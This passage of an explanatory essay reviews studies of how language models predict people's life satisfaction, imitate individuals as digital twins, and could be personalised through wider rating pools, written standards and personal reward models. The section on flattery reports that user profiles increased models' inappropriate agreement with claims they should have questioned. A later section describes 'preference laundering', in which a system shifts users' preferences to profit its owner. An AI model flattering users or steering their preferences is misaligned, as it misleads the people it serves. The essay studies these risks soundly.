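The part of the models' errors that individual characteristics could explain was larger in countries with less internet use, lower income per person and lower scores on the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy. Pataranutaporn and colleagues infer that the models learned mainly from text about richer, better-connected places. They may well be right, but with only 64 countries, it is hard to separate internet use from other things that go with wealth. Poorer countries may also have more people with very low satisfaction, which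 the models predicted badly wherever those people lived. If so, errors would be larger in poorer countries even if the training text were balanced.

### Unicorn voices and dinosaur companions

Pataranutaporn and colleagues suspected that the models were relying on similar wording instead of reasoning about how lives work. To test this, the researchers invented characteristics that no model could have learned about.

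In one of four scenarios, researchers had a language model write fake research papers claiming that people who hear unicorn voices every day are more satisfied with their lives and people with a dinosaur companion are less satisfied. They put these papers in the prompt and asked for predictions about people from the survey, adding one invented detail to each description. The seven details were ordered by similarity of meaning, from unicorn voices to messages from mythical beings, whispers from fairy friends, and so on, up to a pet ancient dragon and finally the dinosaur companion. The fake papers mentioned only the first and last.

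A model that applied the research strictly would have changed its predictions for those two and left the five in between unchanged. GPT, Gemma and Llama instead lowered their predictions gradually along the series. When the researchers swapped the claims, so that dinosaurs were good and unicorn voices bad, the slope reversed. Fake papers on unrelated subjects produced no slope. Claude's predictions moved in the same direction, but too little to distinguish from the untreated model's.

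The researchers conclude that models often treat similar language as if it meant similar concepts. Three models did extend a claim to whatever resembled it, but it is less clear that this was a mistake. Someone who knew only that unicorn voices make people happy might sensibly guess that messages from mythical beings do too. The claims were also in the prompt, while the models had learned their errors about education in training, so the experiment can't establish that resemblance caused those errors. It does suggest how a model could extend praise for one admired life to other lives described in similar language.

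In a last experiment, the researchers told Claude that average life satisfaction is typically lower in sub-Saharan Africa than in most other regions. Claude had previously rated people in Ethiopia, Zimbabwe, Nigeria and Kenya as about as satisfied as comparable Americans, or more satisfied. With the added sentence, its predictions for all four countries fell below those for the United States, which brought them closer to the survey results but still didn't match them. Its predictions for countries in other regions also changed, although the researchers had told it nothing specific about them.

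### Newer models

The four models mostly date from 2024 and have since been replaced, so their exact errors are weak evidence about current assistants. Powdthavee (2026), in *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*, repeated the exercise in September 2026 with six newer models and 93,901 people from 66 countries and territories. The prompts used the survey's own 1-to-10 scale.

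The newer models reproduced the relationship between income and average satisfaction fairly well. Each step up a ten-step income scale was associated with 0.217 more points of satisfaction in people's reports and 0.239 to 0.284 more in the models' predictions. In the earlier result, models understated the relationship, but the two results aren't directly comparable because only the earlier figures were adjusted for other differences between people.

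The models still predicted too little variation between people. Among people on the same income step, reported satisfaction had a typical standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 2.17 points, compared with 0.86 for GPT-5.6 Luna's predictions, 0.90 for Claude Sonnet 5's and 1.64 for Gemini 3.8 Flash's. Across the six models, the spread was 24 to 60 per cent too small. Powdthavee used each provider's default settings, which may differ, so the ranking of the models is uncertain.

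The predictions preserved much of the pattern of which groups vary most. Satisfaction among people on the lowest income step was about 45 per cent more spread out than average in the survey, and about 58 per cent more in Claude's predictions. All six models also matched the survey in predicting more variation among the unemployed, the less educated and people who felt little control over their lives. So these models have learned that satisfaction varies more among poor people than among rich people, even though they understate the variation in both groups.

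Powdthavee also noticed that in the survey's data for Iraq, many people's income step and life satisfaction are nearly identical, which suggests a problem with the data. The 64-country study used the same wave of the survey, and Iraq was among its three least satisfied countries after adjustment. Iraq's result may need correcting, but the models also understated the differences for the other five countries mentioned above.

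### Imitating particular people

A few facts about age and income may not be enough for a language model to answer as a particular person would. A "digital twin" is a model given a great deal of information about one person and instructed to answer as that person. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested twins of 1,784 Americans in 19 new studies. They built each twin by giving GPT-4.1 the person's answers to more than 500 questions from a public dataset, *Twin-2K-500* (2025). The questions covered personality, thinking skills, economic choices and other matters, and took people about two and a half hours to answer.

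The people and their twins then answered the same new questions, which yielded 164 measures on subjects such as politics, privacy, work and news. Peng and colleagues calculated accuracy as 1 minus the average gap between a person's answer and the twin's, divided by the range of the scale. If a person answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answered 6, the accuracy would be 0.833. They also calculated the correlation across people, which shows whether people with higher scores tended to have twins with higher scores.

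| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers without a model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None (the model's ordinary answers) | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 facts such as age, income and religion | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The extra answers did not significantly improve accuracy over 14 demographic facts. They improved the correlation, but at 0.197 it was still weak. The twins' answers were closest to those of the model given only demographic facts, next closest to those of the model given no personal information, and furthest from those of the people they imitated. The twins also varied less than the people did on 154 of the 164 measures.

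Predictions can correlate better with people's answers without being more accurate. Peng and colleagues imagine two people with similar demographics who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 on a seven-point scale. Twins built from demographics might answer 3 for both, while twins with more information might answer 3 and 5. Every prediction is off by one point, but only the second pair puts the two people in the right order. An adviser could use that pair to tell which person felt less in control, but it would give no closer estimate of how either person felt.

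The twins were not very accurate about groups either. Their average answer differed from the people's average by 0.352 standard deviations, and the difference was statistically significant for 105 of the 164 measures. Peng and colleagues estimate that this is roughly as accurate as asking ten people at random. Giving the model 500 of a person's answers instead of 14 facts about them hardly improved its imitation of that person.

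Earlier tests had been more encouraging. According to Peng and colleagues, the twins in the first test of *Twin-2K-500* were 72 per cent accurate, or 88 per cent as accurate as people were when they later answered the same questions again. That implies people matched their own answers only about 82 per cent of the time, so no twin could have been perfect. Another study, which built twins from two-hour interviews, reported a much higher correlation, but calculated it across questions for each person. Such a correlation can be high even if a twin captures nothing distinctive about the person, because almost everyone agrees more with some statements than with others.

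Better models didn't change the results much. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini models, including Gemini 3 Pro, and a version of GPT-4.1 trained further on the dataset. The best correlation was 0.232, from GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off. Models released in 2026 might do better. Most of the questions had little to do with how a person's life goes. But the correlation was lower on questions where people might want to give a socially acceptable answer, and they might also want to do that when asked how they live. Twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views.

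### Why a correct average can hide poor fit

Suppose ten people report their satisfaction, five at 4 and five at 10. A model that predicts 7 for everyone gets the average exactly right and misses each person by 3 points. The errors above and below cancel when we average them, but no individual benefits from an error in someone else's prediction. In general,

average squared error = (average error)² + variance of the errors

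Comparing a model's average with a population's average measures only the first term. Checking each income group or country separately is a stricter test, but errors can still cancel within each group.

Predictions can match the spread of scores in a survey and still be wrong about individuals. Randomly shuffling the scores among respondents would preserve the average, the spread and the share of very unhappy people, but the correlation between shuffled and actual scores would be about zero. The individual errors would also be larger than if everyone were predicted to have the average score. For scores that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.17, the typical error is about 2.4 points with shuffling and about 1.7 with the average.

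That first figure is also a benchmark for the 64-country study, but only a rough one because actual satisfaction scores don't follow a bell curve. GPT-4o mini and Llama, at 1.57, did slightly better than guessing the average would, while Gemma, at 1.80, may have done no better.

So some shrinkage is also right. If a description explains 30 per cent of the variance in satisfaction, the best possible predictions have a standard deviation only 55 per cent as large as that of people's own scores (the square root of 0.30), because the remaining variation comes from things the description leaves out. Powdthavee found that regression also made people look too similar, and notes that predictors that give each person a single score generally do. The narrow spread in the newer models' predictions is therefore weak evidence of bias against unusual people. It becomes harmful when someone treats the predictions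 as a description of how people live, because they show hardly anyone as miserable or as contented as some people are.

Predicting how satisfied someone is also differs from knowing what she wants or what would help her. When Powdthavee raised the income in 2,000 descriptions and changed nothing else, Claude Sonnet 5's predictions rose by 0.154 points per step. An adviser faces a similar question about what would happen to a particular person if one thing in her life changed. But these predictions can't be checked against the survey, because it recorded each person at only one income. Someone might also accept a less satisfying life in order to have a meaningful or eventful one.

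Unlike the models in these studies, an assistant in conversation can learn things from the user that no survey asked about, and personal calibration would build on that. Suppose half of night-shift nurses would be better off working days and half would be worse off. A model could correctly learn that the change makes no difference on average and still be wrong about the nurse who asks. Data on another million nurses would make the average more precise without showing which half she belongs to, but she may be able to tell the assistant in a sentence.

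## Ways to correct the picture

Developers who want to improve an AI's picture of flourishing can collect judgements from a wider range of people, replace votes with a written standard, or have the model learn from the person asking. These approaches address different parts of the problem, so a developer may need more than one.

### Asking a wider range of people

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains instructions for an AI written by 1,500 people born in 75 countries, along with their feedback on 21 language models. Each participant had six conversations with the models: two about anything, two about something important to them, and two about something that people in their community or country disagree on. Up to four models replied to each opening message, and the participant rated every reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The ratings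 therefore show how strongly someone preferred a reply, though two people may mean different things by the same score.

The models' ranking depended on who was rating them. Compared with the overall ranking, one Llama model fell seven places among participants in Asia, and one Mistral model rose seven places among participants in Africa. Participants wrote their own messages, so some of this variation could come from differences in what they talked about. But Kirk and colleagues found that preferences still differed among people who had asked nearly the same thing, such as 14 participants, half of them religious, who asked whether God exists.

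No model suited most people. In the American sample, people chose the most popular model over three others picked at random only 45 per cent of the time.

Kirk and colleagues also simulated small groups choosing one model for everyone. Compared with representative groups of the same size, groups of 100 men tended to choose models that were worse for the American sample as a whole. Groups of 100 white participants tended to choose models that were slightly better for the whole sample but worse for participants who weren't white. The coffee ratings showed the same pattern.

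Changing who rates replies can reverse a preference. *PRISM-X* (2026), a follow-up on personalised training, cites research in which Reddit users favoured informal replies and PRISM participants disliked them. But PRISM samples people who do online tasks in English, and it over-represents white, Western and educated people.

A wider sample of people helps little if they all have to choose between very similar replies. Suppose people tell a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If every reply on offer is secular, their choices can't reveal this difference. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, found that this problem occurs with ordinary requests.

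Researchers surveyed 15,000 adults, with a nationally representative sample of 3,000 in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as one for help in talking to one's mother, and picked one of four replies to each. Most sets of replies varied on one of two dimensions from research on the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which put economic and physical security first, to "self-expression" values, which put individual autonomy first. People in every country spread out widely on both dimensions. When 21 language models answered the same requests in English, nearly all their replies fell in the secular, self-expressive corner, which matched only 41 per cent of people's scores.

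The contrast is probably somewhat overstated. About 14 of each person's 20 requests concerned these dimensions, so a person's score on either one is based on perhaps seven choices, and some people will have scored near an edge by chance. Each model's score averages over many more requests, so chance affects it less. The main analysis also leaves out every occasion when a participant picked Llama's ordinary reply, one of the four options. Still, averaging can't explain why people's scores centred on the balanced replies and the models' didn't.

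Most of the disagreement was between people in the same country, and the two dimensions explained little of the difference between countries. Adding more countries to a sample therefore won't by itself make a model fit individuals.

Developers usually get the replies for a comparison by running a model several times independently. Zhang and colleagues produced sets of four replies this way, and only 15 per cent of the sets included a traditional reply and 30 per cent a survival-minded one. Making the model's choice of words more random didn't reliably help. When they asked a single model to write four replies at once "that represent diverse values", the share of sets with a traditional reply rose to 60 per cent and the share with a survival-minded one to 53 per cent. Each reply written this way depends on the ones before it, which makes near-duplicates less likely.

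They also tested what a model could learn from independently produced replies and from contrasting replies written by one model. They generated both kinds for the opening messages in PRISM and had GPT-4o label the reply that was closer to a chosen value, such as tradition. They then fine-tuned two Llama models on the labels and had GPT-4o compare their replies with those of the original models. The models fine-tuned on independently produced replies won about as often as chance would predict, even when the replies were PRISM's own, from 21 different models. Those fine-tuned on contrasting replies won roughly 70 to 90 per cent of comparisons.

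Zhang and colleagues then built the Community Alignment dataset using contrasting replies. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries, and two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, versus 19 in PRISM. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same replies, so a developer can tell how much people disagree about them.

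The rise to 70 or 90 per cent isn't evidence that anyone got better advice, because GPT-4o both supplied the labels and scored the results. Nobody asked users, such as religious widows, whether the retrained model comforted them. One model also wrote all the contrasting replies, and its range of "diverse values" may not include those of a carer who loves her husband and longs for a break from looking after him. An ordinary reward model trained on the new comparisons will still average them.

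### Writing the standard down

A written standard can include things that rarely win votes, but somebody has to write it. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) propose building it from interviews with users. The interviews produce "values cards", each describing something a person considers important in a particular situation. People then judge whether one card is wiser than another for the same situation, and these judgments form a "moral graph" that links values to wiser ones for each situation. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman hope that models trained on such a graph would work towards collective flourishing instead of simply doing what an operator wants.

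For someone looking after a sick husband, one card might recommend patience and another might recommend honesty about one's limits. If people judged honesty wiser for exhausted carers, an assistant could favour it for them and keep recommending patience to others. This may suit a carer better than a forum's top answer, because people have compared values for her kind of situation and not just the wording of replies. But the graph still reflects other people's idea of what is wise, so an exhausted carer who values patience for religious reasons would find that value included but marked as less wise.

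Developers can also invite the public to draft principles and then train an assistant to follow them, as Anthropic did in 2023 with Collective Constitutional AI. Such a list works best where people agree, for example that an assistant should tell the truth. It is harder to write where they disagree, as PRISM participants did about whether an AI should seem human. A shared list then has to side with the majority, compromise or leave the matter out, which reintroduces the averaging.

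Short principles also leave much of their meaning up to whoever applies them. For example, when Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model, their scoring rule for supportiveness rewarded replies that "validate their views", and their rule for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A citizens' panel could easily vote for social harmony without meaning that a model should leave factual errors uncorrected.

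Developers can use a written standard to test a model as well as to train it. For the Flourishing AI Benchmark, Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues (2025, *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing*) put 1,229 questions to 28 models and scored the answers on seven dimensions: character, close relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith.

Most of the list comes from Tyler VanderWeele, who directs Harvard's Human Flourishing Program. He began with five things that nearly everyone wants for their own sake, then added financial stability because it helps people keep the other five. He saw religious community as a path to flourishing but left it out of the main components. Hilliard and colleagues made faith a seventh dimension, citing research by the Barna Group, which studies faith and culture. Gloo, a technology company that serves churches and other faith organisations,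 directed the work and has a commercial interest in the faith dimension. Every model in the study got its lowest score on that dimension.

Each dimension's score has three parts. The first is accuracy on questions with a correct answer. The second is the grade that a language model acting as an expert in that dimension gives to free-text replies. The third is the grade that the same model gives to replies on other subjects that it rates as relevant to its dimension. The benchmark takes the geometric mean of the three parts (the cube root of their product) and combines the seven dimensions in a similar way. A low score anywhere therefore lowers the total more than it would in an ordinary average.

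The best model, OpenAI's o3, scored 72 out of 100. It scored 43 on faith, and without that dimension its total would have been 78. Its lowest faith score was 25, for replies to questions about other subjects, such as money or health. A user who isn't religious might have been content with the low-scoring replies.

The parts of a score don't always measure the same thing. On character, the models averaged 32 on the questions with correct answers, which came from a multiple-choice test of moral scenarios, and 87 on the free-text questions.

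A list like this could serve someone better than an average does, because it includes things such as meaning, which people may overlook in a quick vote. But the benchmark doesn't test whether advice fits the individual. Hilliard and colleagues put cultural differences outside its scope, and a model could score well by giving everybody the same sound advice. The scoring rules also give zero to a reply that defers or doesn't answer the question, so an assistant that began by asking the night-shift nurse whether she likes her work might score zero.

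### How a personal reward model works

An assistant could also learn from the user's own choices. Nobody will compare a hundred thousand pairs of replies to train a reward model of their own, so a personal reward model learns most of what it needs from other people and only a little from the user. One design gives each reply several shared scores and gives each user a set of weights:

*r*_u(*x*, *y*) = *w*_u1 × *b*_1(*x*, *y*) + *w*_u2 × *b*_2(*x*, *y*) + … + *w*_uK × *b*_K(*x*, *y*)

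Here *r*_u(*x*, *y*) is user *u*'s score for reply *y* to request *x*. The shared scores *b*_1 to *b*_K are called components, and the weights *w*_u1 to *w*_uK measure how much each component matters to that user. Developers first fit the components and many users' weights together, using preference pairs that record who made each choice. For a new user, they keep the components fixed and use the Bradley-Terry formula, as before, to find the weights that best fit her choices. With eight components, they estimate only eight numbers for her.

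In an invented example, one component measures how much a reply favours security and another measures how much it favours freedom. The average user's weights are 1.0 for security and 0.5 for freedom. The nurse's choices suggest weights of 0.6 for security and 1.2 for freedom.

| Reply | Security | Freedom | Average user's score | Nurse's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move to day shifts | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
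| Stay on nights and protect your sleep | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.65 | 1.02 |

The shared components haven't changed, but the preferred reply has. The model estimates a 45 per cent chance that the average user would prefer to stay on nights, and a 60 per cent chance that the nurse would. Real components don't come with names. They are patterns in a model's internal numbers, and researchers have to work out afterwards what each one responds to.

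A few choices are weak evidence of a user's preferences, so developers often pull their estimates for a new user towards the average and let them move away as she makes more choices. *PEBS* (2026) applies this method, called shrinkage, to individual raters. As a baseline, it reports that a reward model trained on the combined choices of 1,113 PRISM participants predicted the choices of 278 others correctly 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A much smaller model did only about three percentage points worse, so using a larger model alone probably won't eliminate the remaining errors.

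*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports a similar limit in a test of user-specific preferences. The best general-purpose model, Gemini 3 Flash, didn't exceed 76 per cent accuracy in any subject area.

Sorensen (2025), in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, describes people in words instead of numerical weights. His system infers a "value profile" from a person's past judgements and uses it to predict how that person will judge other cases. The profiles kept more than 70 per cent of the predictive information in the past judgements. Groups of people with similar profiles also predicted judgements far better than demographic groups of the same size.

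This is more encouraging than the results for digital twins, which gained little from hundreds of personal answers. One possible reason is that Sorensen's profiles are built from the same kind of judgement they predict, while the twins had to predict answers on one subject from answers on another. If so, an assistant might learn more about the nurse from five questions about sleep and work than from a long personality test.

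### Twenty-five calibration questions

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values?*, tested how much a short questionnaire can add. They asked 1,079 Americans which of 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and achievement, they saw in posts from the social media site X. One post said that not all disabilities are visible. Everyone who rated it thought it expressed concern for others and didn't express tradition, but they disagreed a great deal about whether it expressed humility.

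To choose the questions, the researchers had 51 other people rate the same 30 posts on all 19 values, giving 570 combinations of post and value. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the main patterns of variation in a table of numbers, to see how the raters differed. The first 25 patterns accounted for 86 per cent of the disagreement. For each pattern, the researchers took the combination that showed it most strongly and turned it into a question about how far that post reflected that value.

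The researchers trained GPT-4o to predict the consensus rating, using 600 posts on which raters had largely agreed. For each value, they then trained another model to predict a person's own rating from GPT-4o's prediction and that person's 25 answers. The table shows how closely each prediction followed individuals' ratings of new posts.

| Prediction of a person's ratings | Average correlation |
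|---|---|
| GPT-4o without extra training | 0.165 |
| One other person's ratings | 0.201 |
| Average of other people's ratings | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o trained on the consensus | 0.294 |
| GPT-4o trained on the consensus, plus the person's 25 answers | 0.334 |

People therefore agreed with the personalised predictions more than they agreed with one another. The correlations look low partly because they compare rankings of 19 values, many of them rated zero, so a small change in one rating can alter the ranking a lot.

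But most of the improvement came from training on the consensus, which raised the correlation by 0.129. Personalising with the 25 answers raised it by another 0.040. One person's ratings are also noisy, so a steady prediction of what most people would say can beat them without capturing anything personal. The people in the test had also supplied ratings of other posts for training, so the result doesn't show how well the method would work for someone new.

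Seeing humility in a post is also different from wanting a humble life, though for 8 of the 19 values, how strongly people held a value helped predict whether they saw it in posts. The study is good evidence that well-chosen questions can reveal differences in how people read, but weaker evidence that they can reveal what would make someone's life go well.

### The argument for personal models

In June 2026, Gârbacea argued that models should learn each person's preferences instead of a single score that combines everyone's. She claims that this would serve people with unusual preferences much better and that people with common ones would lose nothing. It would also reduce the advantage that current models give to English-speaking, Western and educated users, and let people act on their own values without imposing the majority's norms on them.

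Gârbacea argues that even if today's assistants satisfy most of their users, those users may not know what they are missing, because they have never tried a personalised version. She also thinks the cost of personalisation is manageable, because developers can store a small adjustment for each user and one graphics processor can serve thousands of them. She cites gains of 15 to 30 per cent for personalised models over ordinary ones on LaMP, a test of personalised language tasks.

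Many of her examples are about style, such as whether someone wants a formal or casual tone, or a short or detailed explanation. The argument is strong there, since people usually know which they prefer and lose little if the model guesses wrong. She is more cautious about value-laden, sensitive and emotionally charged subjects, which she thinks need safeguards. Whether to leave a marriage or keep working nights is a value-laden question, so the case for personalising that advice depends on how well the safeguards answer the objections.

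### Flattery and narrowing

A model can flatter a user more easily when it has information about her. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this by writing messages that invited agreement with a claim the model should have questioned, and placing a one-paragraph profile of an invented user before each message. The profiles increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by an average of 6.97 percentage points. The increases ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the increase depended on the profile matching the user.

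The test was deliberately provocative, so it doesn't show how often profiles cause flattery in ordinary use. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that developers could leave the profile out, or summarise it differently, when a request calls for correction. This would work well for a question about vaccines, but less well for a woman who asks whether she was right to stop speaking to her brother. She may need to be told she was partly wrong, in a reply that takes into account what he did. A personal reward model has a similar problem, since it could learn from her choices to favour agreement.

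Personal models could also narrow people's lives. Gârbacea accepts that a system that learns someone's views may keep confirming them, and that people may stop reconsidering their values if an assistant makes their current ones too comfortable. She replies that combined training narrows people too. In one experiment she cites, heavy use of language models led to nearly 70 per cent more essays that stayed neutral on a contested question.

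She proposes requiring personal models to show people a range of views. She also points out that many people don't want to live in a filter bubble, and that a model could learn this wish along with their other preferences. For people who don't have that wish, someone has to decide how much variety is enough. If an assistant keeps suggesting clubs and travel to a man who likes his quiet routine, he may feel that he has been given the average model instead of a personal one.

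### Privacy and sparse data

People are often least willing to share the facts that would most improve advice about their lives. Gârbacea warns that a system may also infer a person's health, politics or sexual orientation from preferences that look harmless. She wants developers to collect only what they need, use methods that don't gather everyone's data in one place, and let users see, correct and delete what the system has learned. A written profile like Sorensen's makes correction easier. The nurse could read "prefers security to adventure" and cross it out, which she couldn't do with a list of weights. But if the profile leaked, other people could read it too.

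Even people who are willing to share may not supply enough data. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) uses Community Alignment annotators, who compared a median of 225 pairs of replies each, and PRISM participants, who have a median of 15 pairs each in the test data. If a method found no personal differences in PRISM, it might have had too little data to detect them. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) trains reward models to adapt quickly to new people, but in one of its tests each new person supplies 50 pairs, which is more than most people would compare before asking a personal question.

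Developers can reduce the burden by choosing informative questions, as Epstein and colleagues did, and by relying on the average until they know more. But relying on the average, known as shrinkage, harms unusual people the most. If the nurse's preferences are far from the average, shrinkage moves her estimates a long way in the wrong direction, and correcting them takes more data than it would for a typical user.

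### Preferences that circumstances have shaped

A personal model could also learn someone's preferences accurately and still serve her badly. People who have gone without something for a long time often stop wanting it, which philosophers call an adaptive preference. The man in the first section who grew up in a monastery is similar, since he can't want a life he has no conception of. Suppose the woman who cares for her husband has had no help for six years and has stopped looking for it. She skips every suggestion about respite care, so the model learns that she doesn't value rest and stops suggesting it. A model based on an average of many people's views would do better here, because it would draw on forum posts telling carers to get help and would at least raise the possibility.

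The system can also shape the preferences it learns. If a user picks sociable suggestions slightly more often than solitary ones, the model may offer more of them, and soon most of her choices will be between two sociable suggestions. Her record will then seem to show a strong taste for company. Gârbacea uses the term "preference laundering" for a worse version, in which a system gradually shifts people's preferences in a direction that profits its owner and then claims to be serving them.

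A developer who worries about adaptive preferences might also make the opposite mistake and treat every modest or unusual wish as a sign that someone has settled for less. They might misjudge a man who is happy seeing few people, for example, because his record of choices could look just like that of someone who has given up on friendship.

### Shared limits and direct questions

Gârbacea's main answer to these risks is "bounded personalization", in which a model may adapt to its user only within limits that are the same for everyone, such as never giving false information or helping one person to harm another. She would set the limits through open deliberation that people can challenge, much as societies make laws even though their members disagree about values. Setting limits is a more modest task for publicly drafted principles than describing the good life, and people probably agree more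 about serious harms than about how to live. But the limits would do little for the carer, because an assistant that never mentions respite care breaks no rule about harm.

The assistant could also ask people what they want. Gârbacea recommends clarifying questions when someone's preferences are unclear, and the answers can clarify what a record of choices leaves ambiguous. The man who lives alone, for example, can say whether he is lonely. The nurse may want different things at the end of a bad shift than on a day off, so the assistant would need to ask her more than once and treat her answers as provisional.

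The wording of a question matters for someone whose hopes have shrunk. If an assistant asks the carer whether she wants help, she may say no out of habit. It could instead ask what she would do with a free afternoon each week if someone she trusted sat with her husband. This gives her an option that isn't among her past choices, and she can still turn it down.
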